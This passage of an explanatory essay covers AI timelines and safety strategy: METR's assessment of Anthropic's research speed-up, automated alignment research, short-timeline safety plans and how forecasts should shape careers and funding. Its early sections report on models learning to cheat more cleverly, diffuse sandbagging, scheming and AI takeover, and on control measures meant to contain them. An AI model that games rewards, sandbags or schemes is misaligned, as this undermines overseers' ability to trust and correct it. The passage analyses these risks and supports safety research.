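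Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is even more pessimistic. He helped invent the main method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He argues that training makes models pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes promising but partial, and expects much faster capability gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research.

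### Can AI do the safety research?

If AI can automate research on capabilities, it should be able to automate safety research too. One reader of Soares's essay used the term "alignment escape velocity" for the hopeful version of this, in which researchers would need only methods good enough to align the present generation of AI, rather than a complete theory, and that generation would then help them align the next. This works as long as each generation finishes its safety work before developers build a more capable one.

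In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

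That is a strong result for work in which an agent can try something, read the score and try again. Thousands of agents could do this at once, so a company with enough computing power might get through years of such work in weeks. But someone had already identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them. The models were also small, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on a frontier model, which may recognise when it is being tested.

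AI has done worse at deciding what is worth trying. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

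Judgement of this kind is close to what Soares means by serial work. A researcher who picks the wrong direction may not find out for a year, and a model that picks badly can spend that year running competent experiments on the wrong question. The human figure of 77% is not high either, which suggests that experts often disagree about what good safety research looks like. AI could still help by reducing the work needed to discover each mistake.

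If AI did the divisible work in the twelve-month project ten times faster, the project would take 4.8 months, the same as with ten times the staff. The team would gain ground if capabilities grew at double the old pace, but would fall behind at four times the old pace. To keep up then, AI would also have to shorten the four sequential months, and so far TASTE gives no sign that it can improve the judgement they depend on.

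The scheme also relies on AI systems doing honest research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which models quietly do worse than they could across many tasks. Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from this would probably be prevented if the misalignment behind it was already known or appeared only in some contexts. A bad capability experiment usually shows up in the scores, but slightly worse safety research could go unnoticed, especially if agents produced more of it than people had time to read.

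### Plans for short timelines

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025, he said that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and that the plans published so far were not nearly detailed enough for the stakes. He mentioned earlier lists by Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, but acknowledged that neither was meant to be a full plan.

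Hobbhahn set two minimum goals. Companies should be able to keep their model weights from being stolen, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research should not be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of its own. To get there, he put the most weight on measures that already existed in some form:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful to how they reach their answers
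- monitoring that reasoning, the models' actions and their internal activity
- "control", meaning safeguards that still work if the model is misaligned
- better tests, and a better understanding of how scheming arises

Hobbhahn put interpretability and other longer-term research in a second layer, reasoning that a plan for 2027 cannot depend on a theoretical breakthrough arriving by then. Someone who accepts Soares's argument will find this order alarming, because it postpones the slowest work.

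Nearly two years later, the plan's goals look sensible but hard to meet. The SL5 Task Force aims to fully protect model weights in 2028 or 2029, later than the date Hobbhahn was planning for. If METR's reviewers are right about Anthropic's evidence, the company could not confidently rule out scheming in a model it was about to use for alignment research.

The same month, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that scheming by early AI systems is not the most likely cause of failure. He was more worried that hurried developers would build much more powerful systems by relying on "slop", research that looks convincing but does not solve the problem, and control does nothing to prevent that. The TASTE results make his concern more plausible, since a model that cannot tell good proposals from bad ones may produce slop without any bad intent.

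Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes how a responsible developer might keep up with its rivals until AI is substantially speeding up the developer's research, then move most of its resources to safety. Before that point, its safety staff would mostly prepare by tightening security, warning others and getting ready to use AI for safety research. The plan avoids spending years of human effort on work that AI may soon do faster, but the developer has to recognise when to switch and be willing to give up its lead. METR's researchers think AI explains much of Anthropic's doubled pace, so a company following Clymer's plan might already have to decide whether to switch.

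## How near rapid progress is, and how anyone can tell

The estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. Within days of hearing about it, several forecasters moved their predicted dates years earlier. Most of the data behind the estimate is secret, so outsiders can't fully check it and have to decide how far to trust it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

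METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

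The published part of the case relies mainly on an index that combines the results of many tests into a single score, so that people can compare models given different tests. The research group Epoch AI produces the index, and Anthropic has its own version, which includes models it has not released. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

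The interval does not account for every source of error. The estimate also depends on which tests and models researchers include and how they fit the trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

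| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Toby Ord, allowing for one unusually large training run | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less closely than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

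*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez's plain-language account of the findings, includes Ord's objection. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A line fitted through a jump is steeper than the progress before or after it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the test scores were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the check convinced him.

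Shlegeris's reply describes METR's reasoning fairly, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

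METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. The timing offers some support, because the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Rodriguez adds that early in 2026 Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, but by August it was doing about a quarter, with people supervising.

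Employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

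METR had reasons for this caution. In May 2026, it found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In February, METR warned that software developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. Its controlled study of developers could also have understated the speed-up, because the true figure could have been much higher among the developers and tasks that selection kept out of the experiment.

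The amount of code written is another rough measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from the same figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

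It is also possible to work backwards from the overall speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress. Models improve through bigger training runs and through better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If they normally account for a share s of progress, and progress as a whole becomes F times as fast, then algorithms must improve

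1 + (F − 1)/s

times as fast. If s is a half and F is 2, that is three times. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that making algorithms improve three times as fast without extra computing power for experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. The table applies the same steps to other values.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Labour needed if algorithms are half of normal progress | Labour needed if they are two-thirds |
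|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| 1.7 times | 6 times | 4 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

Cotra raises the answer for a doubling to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match is weak evidence because the polls were casual and the formula is very simple. The table is more useful for showing how much Ord's objection matters. Even if progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI must be making researchers about three times as productive, provided it caused the whole increase.

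Coding agents may not have caused the acceleration in Anthropic's models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Coding agents were too weak then to explain this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their acceleration could be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later.

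Epoch AI has found that reasoning models show a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as other models', which makes this explanation plausible. It also fits METR's view that other causes mattered at the start. A change in training method should raise the pace once, after which progress is steady, as happened at OpenAI. But if AI is speeding up research, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, but the public cannot examine most of that evidence.

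### Tests and ordinary work

A faster rise in test scores may not mean an equally fast rise in what AI can do for people. Anthropic's index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding problems, and models increasingly score near the maximum on its tests. METR says the connection between test scores and broader ability is uncertain.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. Naam looks at the longest tasks, measured by the time a person would need, that AI completes at least 80% of the time. Inside OpenAI, this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's best-known chart had implied. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so Naam's argument cannot show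 whether progress there has doubled, but it is a good reason to doubt that a doubled index means twice as much improvement in everyday work.

The index can also understate progress. METR noted that AI's scores on mathematics tests had not started improving much faster during a period when AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI ran a test closer to AI research itself. It tested whether AI models could match a training method that people had devised, and the models fell short.

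This result is compatible with METR's. Epoch AI tested whether a model could produce an important idea alone, while Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of their speed-up came from AI assistance. A person who chooses the experiments can save months by having Claude run them, even if Claude would have chosen badly. Epoch AI's test is more relevant to judging how near a superhuman AI researcher is, because a company that relied on AI researchers alone would need them to supply the ideas.

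### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's views have shifted in both directions. In early 2026 the group compared events with its AI 2027 scenario and found that progress was about two-thirds as fast as expected. In August its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

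They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That is roughly what remains of a 1.9-fold pace if a fifth of the increase has other causes. AI 2027 had forecast this speedup for five months later. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model had put its chance of happening by November 2026 below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways.

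| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

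Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. If METR has overestimated Anthropic's speed-up, several of the dates will move later together. The last method depends most directly on METR's figure, because it discards every simulation that does not match that figure. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

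A result that seemed very unlikely beforehand is a reason to change one's mind, but also to check the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that the true speed-up from AI is at least 1.7. Suppose also that an assessment like METR's would report such a figure 70% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if it were false. After reading the report, the forecaster should put the chance at

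(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 23%

This is nearly six times the earlier figure but still well below 50%. Someone who arrives at a much higher probability must trust the measurement more than this hypothetical forecaster does, have other evidence, or think the original 4% was wrong. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, and they think their model was wrong, though they could not determine why.

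Several people outside the group also shifted toward expecting faster progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and thinks some people have overreacted, but also considers much of the shift overdue, because the companies had been describing this acceleration for months.

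Other forecasts are much later, although they concern different milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone | Probably 2027 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Superforecasters, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if this century |
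| Experts, April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if this century |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The panel answered months before METR's report, and AI would miss the panel's milestone if it fell short of the required level in even one occupation. But different definitions can explain only part of the 20-year gap. Someone who accepts both 2027 for the first milestone and 2047 for the third has to believe that an AI better at research than any human would still need two decades to master the rest of office work.

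Ord's milestone is also much broader than what METR measured. One company's progress in AI could double without any visible change in medicine or materials science. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he defends this wide range partly because well-informed people still disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are mistaken. Many of those people also have wide ranges. At the time, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

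Ord argues that people should plan for this whole range rather than a single date. His lower reading of Anthropic's scores in November was consistent with the doubts about self-improvement he had expressed in July. His distribution still gives substantial probability to the AI Futures Project being right.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observed in 2025 that "long" timelines for advanced AI had become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought advanced AI might be 10 to 20 years away and wanted to start preparing. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought preparation premature. By 2025, a short timeline could mean less than five years, and many people known for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20. Planners who accept today's long timelines may therefore have no more time to prepare than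 people with short timelines expected before ChatGPT.

### Who is able to know

The companies see progress first because they use their best models before anyone else. METR's report covers three unreleased Anthropic models (Models 2, 3 and 4) whose training finished between July and October 2026. Adding the newest scores raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed.

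An invented example shows how much the delay can matter. Suppose a company's models have been gaining one point a month on an index and then start gaining two. Individual scores vary by a few points, so nobody can be confident of the change until a model is six points above the old trend. People inside the company can see this after six months, but if the company releases each model four months after building it, outsiders have to wait ten. By then, the company has made progress that would have taken 20 months at the old rate. The real delay was at least as long. The acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025, and METR published its assessment 13 months later.

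Official disclosures also lag. Anthropic's August risk report covered the situation on 15 July, and Model 3 was finished within weeks of the report's publication. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% on it, and Mythos 5, already released, scored 50.3%.

The public version of that report was also more reassuring than the private one. It said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,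 research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI, and reaching it is supposed to bring stronger safeguards. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in another filing on 10 November that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called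 that assessment uncertain. An outsider who tested only that model could not have learned what Anthropic expected from the next one.

Researchers have proposed tracking the automation of AI research directly, instead of inferring it from test scores. Several kinds of record would help:

- **Spending:** If AI is replacing research labour, the share of a company's research budget that goes on computing should rise and the share that goes on salaries should fall. Dearer chips would have the same effect, so this figure needs others beside it.
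- **Researchers' time:** Staff who once wrote code may spend their days choosing experiments and checking results. If they later stop choosing experiments as well, automation has reached the part of the job that Epoch AI's models could not do.
- **Safety and capabilities:** Comparing progress in the two would show whether AI is speeding up the dangerous work more than the protective work.
- **Oversight:** Automation may increase the number of errors that people need to catch while reducing the number of people available to catch them. A company could record how much of its AI systems' work anyone reviews, and how often a system evades the rules meant to control it.

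Anthropic gave METR access to staff numbers, spending on AI agents and documents on autonomous research, which shows that much of this is feasible. But an indicator can easily disappear. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra has proposed a simpler measure: companies would publish their best internal test scores on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have released the model. In the invented example, monthly publication would let outsiders recognise the change after about six or seven months instead of ten. A fixed schedule would also stop companies from choosing when to disclose. The scores would still be only as good as the tests, so someone, preferably outside the companies, would have to replace saturated tests.

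In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that redacting more detailed evidence made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

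The argument for secrecy is strong for anything that would help a rival copy Anthropic's methods. It is weaker for test scores, which show how fast a company is progressing but reveal little about its methods. Competitors may still hurry if the scores show them how far behind they are. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared, so it had a motive to make its progress look fast as well as to protect its secrets.

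For now, what outsiders know about the pace of AI progress depends on what each company lets them see. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence but could not publish that evidence, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Its assessment covers only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable study of whether OpenAI's research has also sped up.

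## How expected timelines change what people work on

People have to choose careers and award grants while forecasters still disagree by decades. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains one such choice by the non-profit, which advises people who want to do good through their work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also researched careers in other fields. In April 2025 it stopped nearly all new work on those fields because its staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. It accepted that the other problems would become more neglected, and called the decision a bet that might not succeed.

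The 80,000 Hours announcement originally referred to AGI "by 2030". In 2026 the organization changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it kept the same strategy. Changing a forecast by a few years often doesn't change the decision based on it.

### Probability times leverage

An effort's leverage in a given timeline is how much good it does if that timeline turns out to be the true one. To find the value of an effort, multiply its leverage in each timeline by the probability of that timeline, and add up the results:

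value = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Suppose a charity can either spend a year helping AI companies write emergency procedures or spend eight years training inspectors to evaluate dangerous AI systems. For simplicity, assume that powerful AI arrives either early (within five years) or late (after the inspectors are ready). All the figures are invented.

| Project | Good done if AI arrives early | Good done if AI arrives late |
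|---|---|---|
| Emergency procedures | 12 | 4 |
| Training inspectors | 0 | 12 |

The procedures do less good if rapid progress arrives late, because the companies would probably have written them by then anyway. If p is the chance that it arrives early, the procedures are worth 12p + 4(1 − p) and the inspectors are worth 12(1 − p).

| Chance of early arrival | Value of procedures | Value of inspectors |
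|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 40% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 2.4 |

The charity should switch from training inspectors only if its estimate is above 40%. A rise from 10% to 30% should therefore not change its plan, but a rise from 30% to 50% should. The choice depends on the leverage figures as much as on the forecast. If the inspectors did 24 units of good in the late case instead of 12, the charity should switch only above 62.5%.

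The charity could also divide its staff. The first few people on a project usually achieve more than the last few, so putting everyone on one project can be wasteful. If each doubling of a team adds the same amount of good, the best split is in proportion to the values in the table. With ten staff and a 20% chance of early arrival, about four should write procedures and six should train inspectors. At 60%, six or seven should write procedures, so a change in the forecast means reassigning a few people instead of the whole staff.

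Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used similar reasoning to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in the five decades after that. Early AI seemed much less likely, but far fewer people would have time to work on it, so each extra person would count for more. Cotton-Barratt compared the value of extra work in the two cases by multiplying three ratios, and took the median guess for each from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

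- Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, because people could see better what it would need.
- Later AI would receive 10 times as much work in total before the deadline.

The product is 3.3, so extra work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

That model assumes that work done now does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that it does, and that the growth continues until the deadline. In that second model, extra work on later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and cautiously concluded that people might be neglecting early AI. The guesses varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess for every ratio and 153 with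 the highest.

### Which work gains from being early

In his 2014 essay on timing, Ord described several factors, including the growth that distinguishes Cotton-Barratt's two models. He also raised the problem of serial work.

The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, which is a reason to wait before working on it. Someone who spent ten years on the safety of self-improving AI might learn that another danger mattered more, that a law would have done more than the research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as research done later.

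Course setting, self-improvement and growth are reasons to start early. Course setting means checking whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction, and an early correction improves more of the work that follows. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as those from a degree or a better-run organisation, and people benefit for longer if they make these gains sooner. Growth means using work now to make more work possible later, for instance by investing money or recruiting people. Ord estimated that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

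In 2014 the median expert in a survey Ord cited gave human-level AI an even chance by 2040. Given that much time, Ord recommended spending about ten years mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, then doing more research on specific risks. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real or give the subject academic standing.

Those ten years are over, and shorter forecasts weaken the case for continuing the same way. A movement that grows by 20% a year is 38 times as large after 20 years but only 1.7 times as large after three. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because researchers can now study systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. Money, skills and political influence remain useful either way, since people can redirect them when they learn more.

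### Automated research by 2027, 2035 or 2045

Many people who work on AI safety think they have the most leverage if advanced AI arrives soon, because the danger would be greater and few others would have time to help. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a self-described rough note published by Forethought in January 2026, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argue that this reasoning leaves out too much. They compare leverage if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without estimating how likely each case is.

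If automation comes in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely achieve it first, most governments will still make little use of AI, and no binding international agreement will exist. If it comes in 2035, people will have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's, but other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and China may be ahead. If it comes in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill also expect AI to improve more slowly after automation if it comes later, which would give institutions more time to react.

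They distinguish two ways to do good:

- **Takeover impact** comes from making an AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- **Trajectory impact** comes from improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup that relies on AI. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

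Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well. Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities to estimate how well it would go.

| Chance of each, if no AI takeover happens | 2027 (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2035 (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2045 (Taylor / MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
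| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They avoid fixing bad values in place or failing to cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as given in the note | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

By Taylor's figures the future is 29% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and by MacAskill's it is 54% more valuable. The note rounds these to "30-50%". The range is the gap between two people's guesses, so the true figure could easily lie outside it. (Taylor's 2045 figures multiply to 0.16 instead of the 0.14 in the note, which would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%.)

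All the inputs are judgements, and Taylor describes most of hers as "illegible guesses". In the first row, for 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead and a 50% chance of ending up under extreme concentration of power if it does. For the United States, the figures are 85% and 22%. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2035, Taylor puts the American risk at only 10%, because slower progress would make a coup harder, but she thinks a Chinese lead is more likely. These two judgements largely explain why the middle date comes out best.

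The method also assumes that nearly all the value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best possible. A reader who would be content with a decent future has less reason to accept the 30% to 50% range. MacAskill and Taylor disagree by a factor of more than three about how likely those in power are to have good values, but this matters little for comparing dates because each of them applies the same outlook to every date in the table. They had expected the future to look best on long timelines, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured short ones.

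Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case. To do as much good in the 2027 case, they would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If 2035 were also twice as likely as 2027, they would have to reduce it by about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well can meet the condition on leverage, because skilled people would be in short supply if AI arrived soon. They think most funders cannot, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety by the end of 2027. Longer timelines give funders time to build up, and perhaps a period when they can pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control. The community that funds much of this work has grown by 10% to 25%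 a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would reach two to six times their 2027 level.

For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour focusing on timelines of more than ten years. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely when society has had longer to prepare. They are unsure whether people could improve the future more if timelines are long, since the AI safety community has close ties to today's leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government or Chinese project.

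Taylor and MacAskill's note appeared ten months before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That finding makes the 2027 case more likely, though it provides little evidence about leverage in each case. A funder who accepted all of their reasoning in January could therefore have good reason to move some money towards quicker projects in November.

### Matching the work to the timeline

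Oscar Delaney, who commented on a draft of the Forethought note, leans instead toward focusing on early arrival. *What timelines to act on*, by Delaney, lists several reasons besides the shortage of people. It is easier to predict which companies, techniques and politicians will matter in two years than in twenty. People who prepare for early arrival can also change plans if it doesn't happen, while those who prepare for late arrival may have no time to adjust.

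There are also reasons to focus on scenarios where rapid AI progress comes later. Many people in AI safety are young and will be more influential by then. Some work pays off only after many steps or years of growth. A later American government might also be more willing to regulate AI than the Trump administration.

Two of Delaney's considerations depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Someone who expects AI to go well may think disaster is likely only if AI arrives unusually soon, and so prepare for early arrival. Someone who expects disaster may think humanity has a chance only if AI arrives late, and so prepare for that. Both positions follow from the rule that effort matters most where the outcome is in doubt. In a standard model of success, the effect of a little extra work is proportional to d(1 − d), where d is the chance of disaster, so it is greatest when d is 50%.

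| | Chance of disaster if AI arrives early | Chance if it arrives late | Where extra work does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 2% | Early, by about 8 times |
| Pessimist | 99% | 80% | Late, by about 16 times |

Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on short timelines are slightly stronger, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. For a forecaster whose median is five years away, that date might be three years away. Delaney calls this approach very simplistic and does not derive the figure from a calculation. In principle, people should weigh their impact across all timelines, as in the charity example.

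The next table combines the views of Delaney, Forethought and Ord on which work suits which timelines. Its reasons are based partly on the lead times of earlier laws and training programmes.

| Work | Timelines it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy inside AI companies | Very short | Today's leading companies are likely still to be in front |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Short | Nobody has to wait for a discovery |
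| American law and policy | All | The United States leads now, and officials can use existing powers before a new law is ready |
| Law and policy in medium-sized countries | Medium and long | Their influence on AI development takes time to build |
| Training researchers | Medium and long | A doctorate takes three to six years |
| Founding a research field | Long | The founders have to attract and train the people who will do most of the work |
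| Building AI safety research in China | Medium and long | It is slow, and China is more likely to lead later |
| Supporting candidates for junior political office | Medium and long | They need years to reach more powerful posts |

Most entries describe only a general tendency. Recruiting an experienced engineer into safety research can help within months, and passing American legislation can take as long as completing a doctorate. For privacy, deleting old personal data is useful whether rapid AI progress is near or far off, while a new data-protection law makes more sense if it is far off.

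Two people with the same forecast may be right to work on different things. Delaney thinks that staff at leading AI companies and senior officials should focus on very short timelines, and secondary-school pupils on longer ones. A pupil who left school at 17 to work on AI safety would miss out on most of the skills that could make the work useful.

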